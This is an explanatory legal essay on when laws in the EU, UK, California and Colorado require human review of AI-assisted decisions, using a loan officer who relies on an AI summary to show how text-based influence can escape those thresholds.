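# Materiality triggers for mandatory human review, and how AI influence escapes them

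## What a trigger for human review is

A review trigger is the condition under which a rule requires human review or oversight of an AI-assisted decision. Rules with such triggers exist in data protection and consumer law, banking, medicine, the courts and asylum procedure, because organisations in all these fields use AI to help make decisions that seriously affect people. Few lawmakers want a human check on every use of software, so they require one only above some threshold, often based on how much the AI contributed to the decision. For example, the duty may begin when a decision is "solely automated" or when an AI output "materially influences" it.

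A loan officer at a bank receives a mortgage application with sixty pages of payslips, bank statements and credit history, including a letter explaining two missed payments. An AI tool condenses the file to one page, without giving a score or a recommendation. The officer reads only that page and refuses the loan. Because a human made the decision, a rule requiring human review of fully automated decisions seems not to apply, even though everything the officer knew about the applicant came from the tool.

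### Four components

A trigger for human review specifies which decisions count, which technology counts, how much influence the AI must have had, and what duty follows. The duty applies only if a case meets the first three conditions.

Rules of this kind cover consequential decisions, meaning those with serious effects on a person, and lawmakers usually list them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care and essential government services. The EU's AI Act has a more detailed list, Annex III, which names particular uses of AI within eight broad areas. One of those uses is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a mortgage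 counts as an essential service, but a holiday loan does not. A loan to a company is also excluded, even when the lender checks the owner's personal credit. Both laws are meant to cover decisions like the officer's refusal of a mortgage to a private customer.

Whether the officer's summariser counts as covered technology is a harder question. Colorado's definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), from the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, singled out those words when it advised lenders to examine their systems, and "assist" could describe a one-page summary. But the statute also lists technology that falls outside the definition. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, counts sixteen examples, three of which presume that a human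 takes part in the analysis. The exclusions include calculators, firewalls, and tools that a person uses solely to summarise or draft information for certain kinds of human review. The officer's summariser may well be excluded on that last ground, before anyone has asked how much it mattered to the decision.

The next part of a trigger is the influence threshold, which sets how much an AI output must contribute to a decision before the rule applies. Influence that meets the threshold is material influence, and each rule defines it differently. California's regulations apply where technology "replace[s] or substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, as quoted to Colorado's regulators by CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies. Colorado requires only that the output be a more than minimal factor in the decision and affect the outcome. Byte Back points out that California's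 definition depends on the human's role, while Colorado's omits it. The two sets of rules take effect on the same day with what Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "vastly different thresholds". In the mortgage example, a Californian would have to argue that an officer who reads only the summary has in effect given the decision to the tool, while a Coloradan would have to argue that the summary changed the result.

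The duty comes last, and it can be weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. In Colorado the officer can still refuse the loan. The lender must offer meaningful human review only after the applicant has suffered an adverse outcome and asked for review, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Meaningful human review means review by someone with the authority, information, training and time to change the outcome. Colorado's definition doesn't mention time, but it does require the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence where it is available, and not to default to the system's output. A reviewer who read only the summary, as the loan officer did, would not meet that definition. However, the definition applies only once the trigger has been met, and a summariser may never meet it.

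### Stakes, influence and action

Triggers also differ in what sets them off. A trigger by stakes depends on how serious the decision is. For example, a bank might require a second person to review every refused mortgage, whether or not it used AI. A trigger by influence depends on how much the AI contributed, so the bank might require review only if a computed risk score counted towards the refusal. A trigger by action depends on what the software is about to do. The bank might let software assemble a loan file unsupervised but require an employee's approval before it sends the money.

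The officer's refusal sets off the stakes trigger with no further inquiry. It sets off the influence trigger only if someone can establish how the summary affected the officer's judgement, and not at all in the version just given, because there was no score. It doesn't set off the action trigger, which covers payments, because the tool made none. A bank could add refusal letters to the list of steps that need approval, but someone has to think of that beforehand.

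The triggers also differ in how easily they can be proved. A compliance officer can tell from the file that a case is a mortgage refusal, and a computer log will show that a payment is about to go out. Influence is the hardest to establish because it depends on how a person reasoned, often months earlier, and that person may not know whether an output influenced them. Influence triggers remain in use because they target what worries people about AI in decisions, which is that its contribution may be large and unexamined.

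Actual laws mix these kinds of trigger. The AI Act starts with stakes. A system is in principle "high-risk" if its provider (the company that develops it) intends it for a use listed in Annex III. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape that label simply by requiring a human to take part. Article 6, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, then adds a test of influence. It exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome. One ground for exemption is that the system performs only a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching, before a case is assessed.

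The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, in the same Act, contains an action trigger. It applies to remote biometric identification, which matches a face or other bodily trait to a person at a distance. A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The software can search and match without this check. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where national or EU law considers double verification disproportionate.

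### Reviewing one decision and overseeing a whole system

Colorado's duty attaches to a single decision, so an applicant who is refused a loan gets that refusal reconsidered. Apart from its rule on biometric matches, Article 14 instead requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider builds in some safeguards and specifies others for the deployer to put in place. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. These measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

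Neither duty can replace the other. If the summariser regularly leaves out letters that explain missed payments, a reviewer who handles one complaint may correct that case without seeing the pattern, and applicants who do not complain get no review. A team that monitors the whole system might find the fault in a week by comparing a few hundred summaries with their source records (the original files from which the tool made them). But system-wide oversight does not guarantee that anyone will open a particular applicant's file. A bank could have trained staff, a stop button and good manuals, and still refuse this customer based on one page.

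Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. This danger bears directly on the loan officer, and the article mentions in particular systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions. So the EU's legislators did recognise that a system can mislead people merely by informing them. But Article 14 applies only once a system counts as high-risk, and a tool that only supplies information is more likely than most to escape that class under Article 6.

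### Why rules have thresholds at all

Requiring human review of every decision in which AI played any part would be simpler, but the usual objection is that it would cost too much. To use invented numbers, a lender that receives 10,000 applications a month and spends twenty minutes on a proper second reading of each would need more than 3,300 hours a month, or about twenty full-time employees who do nothing else. A lender that automated to save those hours would see little point in the software. A reviewer with a hundred files a day, nearly all of them unproblematic, will also start to approve them without reading them properly, so the review will protect nobody.

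Cost figures are scarce. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. For the department's own costs, the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the Act would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That is too little staff to police every use of software in every Colorado bank, hospital and personnel office, so a narrow trigger suits the department as well as the businesses it regulates.

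The other reason is scope, which has more to do with drafting than money. Read literally, Colorado's phrase about technology that processes personal data and helps with a decision would cover a spreadsheet in which the officer adds up an applicant's income, and might cover the spell-checker used on the refusal letter. The law therefore excludes spell-checking by name, along with spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says the law no longer treats every "AI-adjacent business tool" as high-risk. The Commission gives a similar reason for Annex III's closed list, which is meant to spare most AI systems in the eight areas an unnecessary burden.

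These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they do not settle where it should be. Industry would like it higher. CCIA warned that the uncertainties in Colorado's law could disrupt routine business. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the Act where a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if someone refers to the output along the way. That seems right for a spell-checker, but the presumption would also clear the loan officer, who had full authority over the mortgage and did not look at the evidence. A presumption based on authority will miss every case in which the person with authority to decide lacks knowledge of the case.

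### Influence that arrives as text

The officer's summary may have had an indirect influence on the decision. Indirect influence is an effect that comes from selecting, ordering, wording or drafting information, without a score or a recommendation. Any of the four could have led the officer to refuse the application. The summary might leave out the letter about the missed payments, or put the missed payments in its first line and fifteen years of steady employment in its last. It might call the applicant's income "irregular" when the payslips show seasonal work. If the tool also drafts a refusal letter for the officer to edit, approving the application takes more effort than refusing it. The tool can do all of this without writing a false sentence or telling the officer what to do.

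It is unclear how EU or Colorado law would treat a tool that summarises an application for the person deciding it. The credit section of the Commission's draft includes no such tool among its practical examples. The answer would depend largely on whether the summary only arranges the file or also evaluates the applicant, and "income irregular" could be read as doing either. Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), published in a recruitment newsletter, reports that the state will presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. A plain summary is none of these, so anyone who claims it influenced the decision would have to show that without the presumption.

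The problem gets worse over time because of drift, a growing gap between a tool's classification and its present influence on decisions. The bank may have bought the summariser to index documents, a task that hardly anyone would want a rule to cover. An update then adds a short paragraph on "points to note". The officers find it reliable, and after some months they stop opening the files. The classification stays the same, even though the officers now rely on the tool much more after a small change to it. In the EU, the provider classifies a system by its intended use before it goes on the market, when nobody has formed habits around it. Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, but only for technology that the Act already covers. The maker of an exempt summariser has no such duty until the Act covers the tool, and deployers could not learn from a software notice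 that their officers had stopped reading the files.

A threshold that legislators wrote with scores and recommendations in mind may not cover influence exerted through text, such as a summary. Lowering it enough to cover every summary would also require review of decisions made with spreadsheets and spell-checkers, which is the burden that led to thresholds. If it stays where it is, a tool can determine the outcome of a mortgage application without scoring or recommending anything, and the applicant may have no right to ask for a person to read the file.

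## Rules that apply when no human meaningfully takes part

The older influence thresholds measure the AI's contribution indirectly, by what is left for a person to do. The duties begin when a person has no meaningful part in the decision. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

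### Article 22 and the way around it

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has serious effects of the kind just described. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. If all three conditions hold, the organisation may not decide in that way unless it needs the decision for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

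These heavy consequences depend on the word "solely". A bank whose software refuses loans by itself has to find an exception, explain the software's logic and, in most cases, provide a human on request. If the bank pays an employee to click "confirm" on each refusal, the decision is, on a literal reading, no longer solely automated and Article 22 no longer applies. The bank would then escape the article by involving a human, which is also the remedy the article offers, and the wording doesn't specify how much that human must do.

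In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advised that reviewers had to check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, and that a decision someone merely rubber-stamped could still fall under Article 22 (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that many decisions outside the article still carry duties of human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. But these duties don't include the specific rights that Article 22 gives the applicant, and the courts had to settle who has those rights.

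### SCHUFA: a score that was already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that computes credit scores. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts from the group's past behaviour how likely that person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an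 automated decision.

The Court held that producing the score was a decision in its own right where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. This was also profiling, the GDPR's term for automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as their reliability or economic situation. The effects were serious because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is low. The score therefore played a "determining role".

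The judges then considered the opposite view, that the score is only a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal is the only decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, since it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court thought this view would create a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

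The judgment narrows the loophole by placing the decision earlier, before any human takes part, so a loan officer who later signs the refusal does not change SCHUFA's position. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the judgment extended Article 22 to companies that generate scores for others to use.

The scope of the ruling is less certain, because the Court did not investigate how lenders behave. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description. They also put no figure on "strongly". Refusal in almost all low-score cases is enough, but the part of the judgment that sets out the test does not make clear whether refusal in 70% of them would be.

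### Would a summary without a score count?

The loan officer from the mortgage example read a one-page AI summary, opened nothing else and refused the loan. The summary contained no score, but SCHUFA's reasoning can still be applied to it condition by condition.

The first condition depends on what the page contains. The Court's idea of a decision is broad, and nothing in its reasoning requires the result to be a number. A court could plausibly treat a sentence such as "repayment record poor, income irregular" as a score in words because it is a conclusion about the applicant, whereas a page that lists payslips by date and quotes the bank statements contains no such conclusion. The second condition also depends on the page's contents. Software wrote the page unaided, so the processing was automatic, but it was profiling only if it evaluated the applicant.

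The condition about effects is the hardest to meet. Anyone with the data can count how often a low score led to a refusal, but a summary has no equivalent of a low score. The officer depended on the summary completely, more than many lenders depend on SCHUFA, yet the same officer will approve some applicants and refuse others after reading such summaries, so there is no figure like "almost all cases". An applicant could try to construct one, for instance by showing that the bank refuses nearly everyone whose summary mentions missed payments. The bank would reply that missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan and that its officers would have done the same after reading the whole file. To answer that, the applicant would have to know what the officer would have decided without the tool.

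The two situations also differ in who holds the relevant information. SCHUFA was a separate company with secrets of its own, and the Court stressed that three parties were involved. A bank would more likely run the summariser itself, or use a supplier acting on its instructions, so the applicant could question the organisation that made the decision. The argument about a gap in protection is therefore much weaker. The warning against calling influential work "preparatory" still applies, and it would be the applicant's best argument.

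SCHUFA probably covers a summary that grades the applicant in words, provided that officers almost always follow it, but probably not one that only selects and orders facts. The ruling may therefore not help this applicant, because the damage may have come from leaving out the letter that explained the missed payments, and leaving out a letter is not an evaluation of the applicant.

### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

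The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a different problem, in which humans take part but contribute little. On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, it decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts because it believed they had committed fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that judgment, records that the drivers lost significant income and that there had been no personal contact with them.

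Uber argued that employees had reviewed the algorithm's findings, and the court of first instance agreed in 2021. The appeal court disagreed and treated the deactivations as automated despite the human reviews. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister on the drivers' side, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

The other cases were about less dramatic decisions. According to WageIndicator, the information the drivers wanted from Ola included their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated trips. The appeal court counted several such processes as automated decisions, including trip allocation, pricing and fraud scoring. The lower court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) was the first time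 a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal the companies also argued trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had against OQ, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court would not let them withhold information relevant to explaining the algorithms' decisions on that ground.

The finding that review was symbolic is a finding of fact, so a court has to make it again for each company. A firm that trains its reviewers, has them speak to the driver and keeps notes may win the next case. The finding also concerns people who confirm a conclusion that a machine has already reached. The loan officer in the mortgage example instead read a page, thought about it and came to a view. That is much more than a symbolic act, even though the officer had only that page to consider.

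### The UK writes "meaningful" into the statute

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, so British courts no longer have to read this condition into the word "solely". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

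The rules for fully automated decisions are lighter than before. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Most fully automated decisions with serious effects are now lawful if the organisation informs the person about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The reform's supporters could fairly claim that it gives organisations less reason to add a token human. A British bank can now refuse loans automatically if it provides the four safeguards, whereas under the old article it had to fit one of the exceptions or involve a human.

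Two other parts of the Act set this threshold differently. For the intelligence services, processing counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it. Police rules are stricter in one situation. A force may omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, even if the person affected does not ask. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not involve a human meaningfully, so the threshold could change without a new Act.

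The statute doesn't define "meaningful", but the ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. Its chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply at all. Intervention is the review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the draft, a reviewer needs real authority, an understanding of the output and the power to override it, and rubber-stamping doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that involvement must be "active and not tokenistic".

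The draft is broader on what counts as a decision. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* quotes the opening words of the ICO's proposed definition, "a conclusion or outcome", and Slaughter and May mention an example in which recommendations nudge teenagers towards content that promotes unhealthy eating. If such a recommendation is a decision, a summary that describes an applicant's income as irregular might be one too. The applicant would still have to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. The reference to profiling helps the applicant show this if the summary evaluates them, and the words "among other things" leave room to consider whether the officer opened the file.

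The ICO's website presents the guidance as a draft, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in the year. The guidance will inform a forthcoming statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The draft does not bind the courts, so how much a reviewer must do remains partly uncertain.

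### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

California reached a similar test after first proposing a much wider one. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, meaning that a person used its output as "a key factor". The agency's example was a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor in a significant decision. The rules would therefore have applied even if a human took a full and thoughtful part.

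The draft included two spreadsheet examples, in which the classification depended on what the tool contributed rather than on the type of software. A company that runs a regression on its best managers' data, and then promotes junior staff who share their characteristics, would be using automated decision-making technology. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to add up scores that colleagues have given to junior staff would not be, because the software only organises human evaluations. The agency later deleted the examples as unnecessary.

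In May 2025 it also changed "facilitate" to "replace". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology, risk assessments, cybersecurity audits* quotes the final definition, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision", and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

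If a business fails any of them in a significant decision, such as one on lending, housing or employment, it must give notice before using the technology, let people opt out and tell them on request how it used the technology in their case. In some cases it need not offer the opt-out, for instance if it lets people appeal to a human. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets the compliance date at 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that a business already using the technology must comply by that date, and one that starts later must comply for as long as it uses the technology for significant decisions.

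The second condition for involvement helps the refused mortgage applicant more than the word "replace" would suggest. The payslips and the letter about missed payments were relevant, and the officer read neither. The applicant could argue that there was no human involvement as California defines it, so the bank in effect let the summariser decide. The bank has two good replies. First, a summary that recommends nothing leaves the decision to the officer, so the tool can hardly have replaced the officer. Second, the CPPA says in *FSOR Appendix B*, its response to public comments, that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. It is unclear how a regulator would rule, but California's definition at least covers what the reviewer read, which Article 22 never mentions.

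### The case for these tests, and the case against

The main argument for asking whether a human took part is that a business can answer the question easily, because it knows which of its processes run without staff and doesn't have to work out how a score affected somebody's thinking. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives similar grounds for the narrower wording. The agency wanted to focus on riskier uses, simplify the task for businesses and align more closely with other jurisdictions' laws, and it left open the possibility of a wider definition later. According to Privacy World's *Revised draft California privacy regulations lessen impact on business* (2025), the revision cut the projected cost of the rules on automated decisions by 83%. Changes to the list of covered decisions and other requirements contributed to that figure, so it doesn't show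 how much of the cost came from the word "facilitate". IAPP's *CPPA board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit* quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, as saying that the new text pulled back "from consumer protection and in favor of businesses" further than the board had asked.

The main argument against the tests is that they reward a business for adding a human who does very little. In *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, the American advocacy group Consumer Watchdog imagines one person signing off hundreds of automated decisions a day. At 300 a day, an eight-hour shift leaves 96 seconds for each. People who commented on California's draft said businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around a New York City law on hiring software. Others raised automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers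 have enough time and resources as well as authority.

The agency answered that no change was necessary. In its view, a business cannot certify itself out of the rules, because the definition is a standard of performance and a reviewer who analyses an output must by implication spend the necessary time on it. That reading is sensible, but it appears in a reply to comments. The regulation itself doesn't mention time, and neither does Colorado's definition of meaningful human review. The Uber appeal is better evidence for the defence, because the court examined a claim of human review and rejected it. To get that result, drivers had to sue, lose on the point and then win on appeal, two years after the first ruling.

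UK figures suggest that the reach of these rules depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that 1% of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO says that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because humans keep some part in them, and it doesn't infer from the figures that automation is rare. In a separate survey, 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and a court may not accept checks that a manager considers sufficient. The ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

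A stricter reading of "meaningful" would catch more of these cases, but the test would no longer be easy to apply, which was its appeal. A regulator would have to find out how long reviewers spent on each case, which documents they opened and how often they changed the result. Businesses in California complained that "human involvement" was too vague to follow, consumer advocates complained that it was too vague to enforce, and both complaints had some merit.

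Better reviewers would not solve the problem of incomplete summaries, because even a conscientious officer cannot weigh a letter that the summary leaves out. Some critics of California's rule asked for a different kind of rule, covering systems that "assist" a human decision or on whose outputs people "heavily rely", but the CPPA declined.

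## Rules that apply when an output materially influences a decision

Colorado has the kind of rule that California declined to adopt, and the EU has a different form of it. Both laws set the influence threshold by what an AI output contributes to a decision. If the output had enough effect, the rule applies to a bank even when its loan officer thinks hard about the application. But both laws exempt some tools that only prepare or present information, and whether they cover the summariser in the mortgage example depends mostly on those exemptions.

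### Colorado's definition

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect, whose duties depended on whether AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, an AI system only had to assist with the decision and be capable of altering it to meet that test. The article, written about the proposal that preceded the 2026 Act, calls "materially influence" a higher bar. Under the new wording, the output must have actually affected the outcome.

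The legislature also cut back the duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care among those dropped. These would have made companies examine a system as a whole. The new Act relies mainly on telling people about the technology and letting them contest a bad result, and both apply only if the technology meets the definition.

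An output must meet two conditions to fit the definition. First, it must be a "non-de minimis factor" that someone uses in making the decision ("de minimis" means too small to matter). Second, it must affect the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" the decision is made. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

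The second condition can be read in two ways. "Affects the outcome" suggests that the result would have been different without the output, which the applicant would find difficult to show. But the closing words are about how a decision is made, and an officer who reads one page instead of sixty has made the decision differently. A lawyer for the bank would answer that the word "including" makes the closing words an example of affecting the outcome, so a change in method doesn't count unless it also changes the result. The Act doesn't settle the point, but it lets the attorney general clarify the definition with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

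### How the attorney general filled it in

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two readings of "de minimis" and invited comments on both. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", however much weight other factors had. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis unless it is substantial, and it may be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role.

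Suppose the bank's software gives each applicant a risk score, and the officer reads the whole file and lets the score influence the decision slightly. The score would count under Standard 1 but probably not under Standard 2. The choice of standard would matter less for the officer who read only a summary. One consideration under Standard 1 is whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, and Standard 2 depends on whether they reviewed and analysed other information, which this officer did not.

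According to Crenshaw, the department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw works for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had favoured that standard. That choice brought the phrase "substantial factor" back into Colorado's rules, though with a narrower meaning than in the 2024 act.

The October draft also kept a presumption of influence. In the August version, the presumption covers an output about the individual that limits the available options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or "other inference". The decision-maker must have reviewed the output before or while deciding, or someone must have used it to screen the data that the decision-maker saw. The decision must also be consistent with the output. The company can rebut the presumption, which under Standard 2 would mean showing that a person with the necessary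 authority and understanding independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the result.

Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, and the objection has some merit. If an officer and a scoring tool, working separately, would agree on 90 of 100 applications, then once the officer sees the scores, the presumption covers all 90 decisions, including those the officer would have made anyway. But the bank can rebut the presumption with evidence the applicant doesn't have, such as a record of the documents the officer opened. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what went on in the officer's mind. Crenshaw wanted to drop the consistency condition and rely instead on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review. The final rules of 19 November still contain a presumption.

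The August notice defined "other inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the technology reaches. "Income irregular" is a characterisation, so a summary containing those words could trigger the presumption even if it gave no score. That helps the mortgage applicant only if the summariser counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

Business groups from technology, banking and other sectors also objected to the short implementation window at the hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

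Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the 2024 act and that enforcement is suspended. This probably does not affect the new Act, since the legislature has replaced the law that xAI challenged. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, as did Zweifel-Keegan on 20 November. A company that waited for the courts would be taking a considerable risk.

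### What the applicant gets if the trigger is met

The Colorado General Assembly set four conditions for meaningful human review, in addition to authority over the decision. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output, have training in conducting the review, and have enough information to understand the output, including its intended use, its limitations, the categories of data used and the main factors behind it.

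For the mortgage applicant, such a review would be valuable. Someone would open the file and find the letter explaining the missed payments.

A person has a right to a review only if the outcome is adverse (such as a refusal or materially worse terms), they request a review, and the review is commercially reasonable. The last condition is the least clear because the Act doesn't define it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft of 11 August, lists seven considerations, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of reading the primary evidence and the cost of the review. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its example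 is a landlord who refuses to renew a lease based on a prediction about rent. It is debatable whether a refused mortgage is comparable, because the applicant may still have somewhere to live.

Another example in the August draft weakens the requirement to consider evidence. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and does not have to look at the underlying evidence. This is sensible when the refusal follows from a fixed cut-off, but wrong for a summariser, which can work as designed and still leave a letter out of its summary. However, under another part of the draft, the reviewer would probably have to consider the evidence the applicant supplies if the system lacked important information.

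The August draft also prohibits ADMT from assisting in the review. However, a tool that only summarises may not be ADMT, so a reviewer might be able to start with a new AI summary of the same file. The reviewer would still have to consider primary evidence, but might use the summary to choose which documents to open. According to Crenshaw, the standards for reviewers in the October version remained more prescriptive than the Act.

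Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act gives applicants no right to sue. OQ could take her dispute over a SCHUFA score to court herself, but a refused borrower in Colorado has to rely on the attorney general to act. Until 2030, a company generally gets sixty days to correct a violation if the attorney general considers correction possible.

### Colorado's two exemptions for summaries

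The Act exempts summaries in two places. The definition of ADMT excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for certain kinds of human review. The definition of a consequential decision excludes actions in which someone uses ADMT to summarise, organise or present information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

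Under the Act, material influence is a property of an ADMT output, so a tool that isn't ADMT is never assessed for influence. The Colorado Department of Law stated this conclusion explicitly in both of its proposed standards. The conditional exemption, by contrast, can't be applied without assessing influence.

The tool exemption applies to information "for human review of administrative processing", an unclear phrase that the department's notice repeats. Read literally, it covers a tool that helps someone check administrative work, but not one that helps someone decide a mortgage application. If "of" is a mistake for "or", the exemption covers tools for any kind of human review. The literal reading at least gives the conditional exemption a clear purpose. On the wider reading, nearly every summariser falls outside the definition of ADMT, and the conditional exemption applies only to products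 that do several things, such as a lending platform that scores some applications and only summarises others.

To see how the exemptions work, suppose the letter in the mortgage file is from the applicant's previous bank and admits that the two payments failed because of its own error. Any competent officer who read it would approve the loan. The summary correctly lists the two missed payments but leaves out the letter, and the officer refuses the loan after reading the summary.

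If the tool exemption applies, the summariser isn't ADMT because it only summarised, even though the missing letter would have reversed the decision. The bank therefore doesn't have to tell the applicant that it used the tool or offer a review.

If only the conditional exemption is available, the summariser counts as ADMT, and the applicant can argue that it produced an inference because it must have classified the letter as unimportant to leave it out. This argument probably fails. The condition refers to what the system produces, and the page contains two dates and two amounts but no opinion or classification, so the summary remains exempt.

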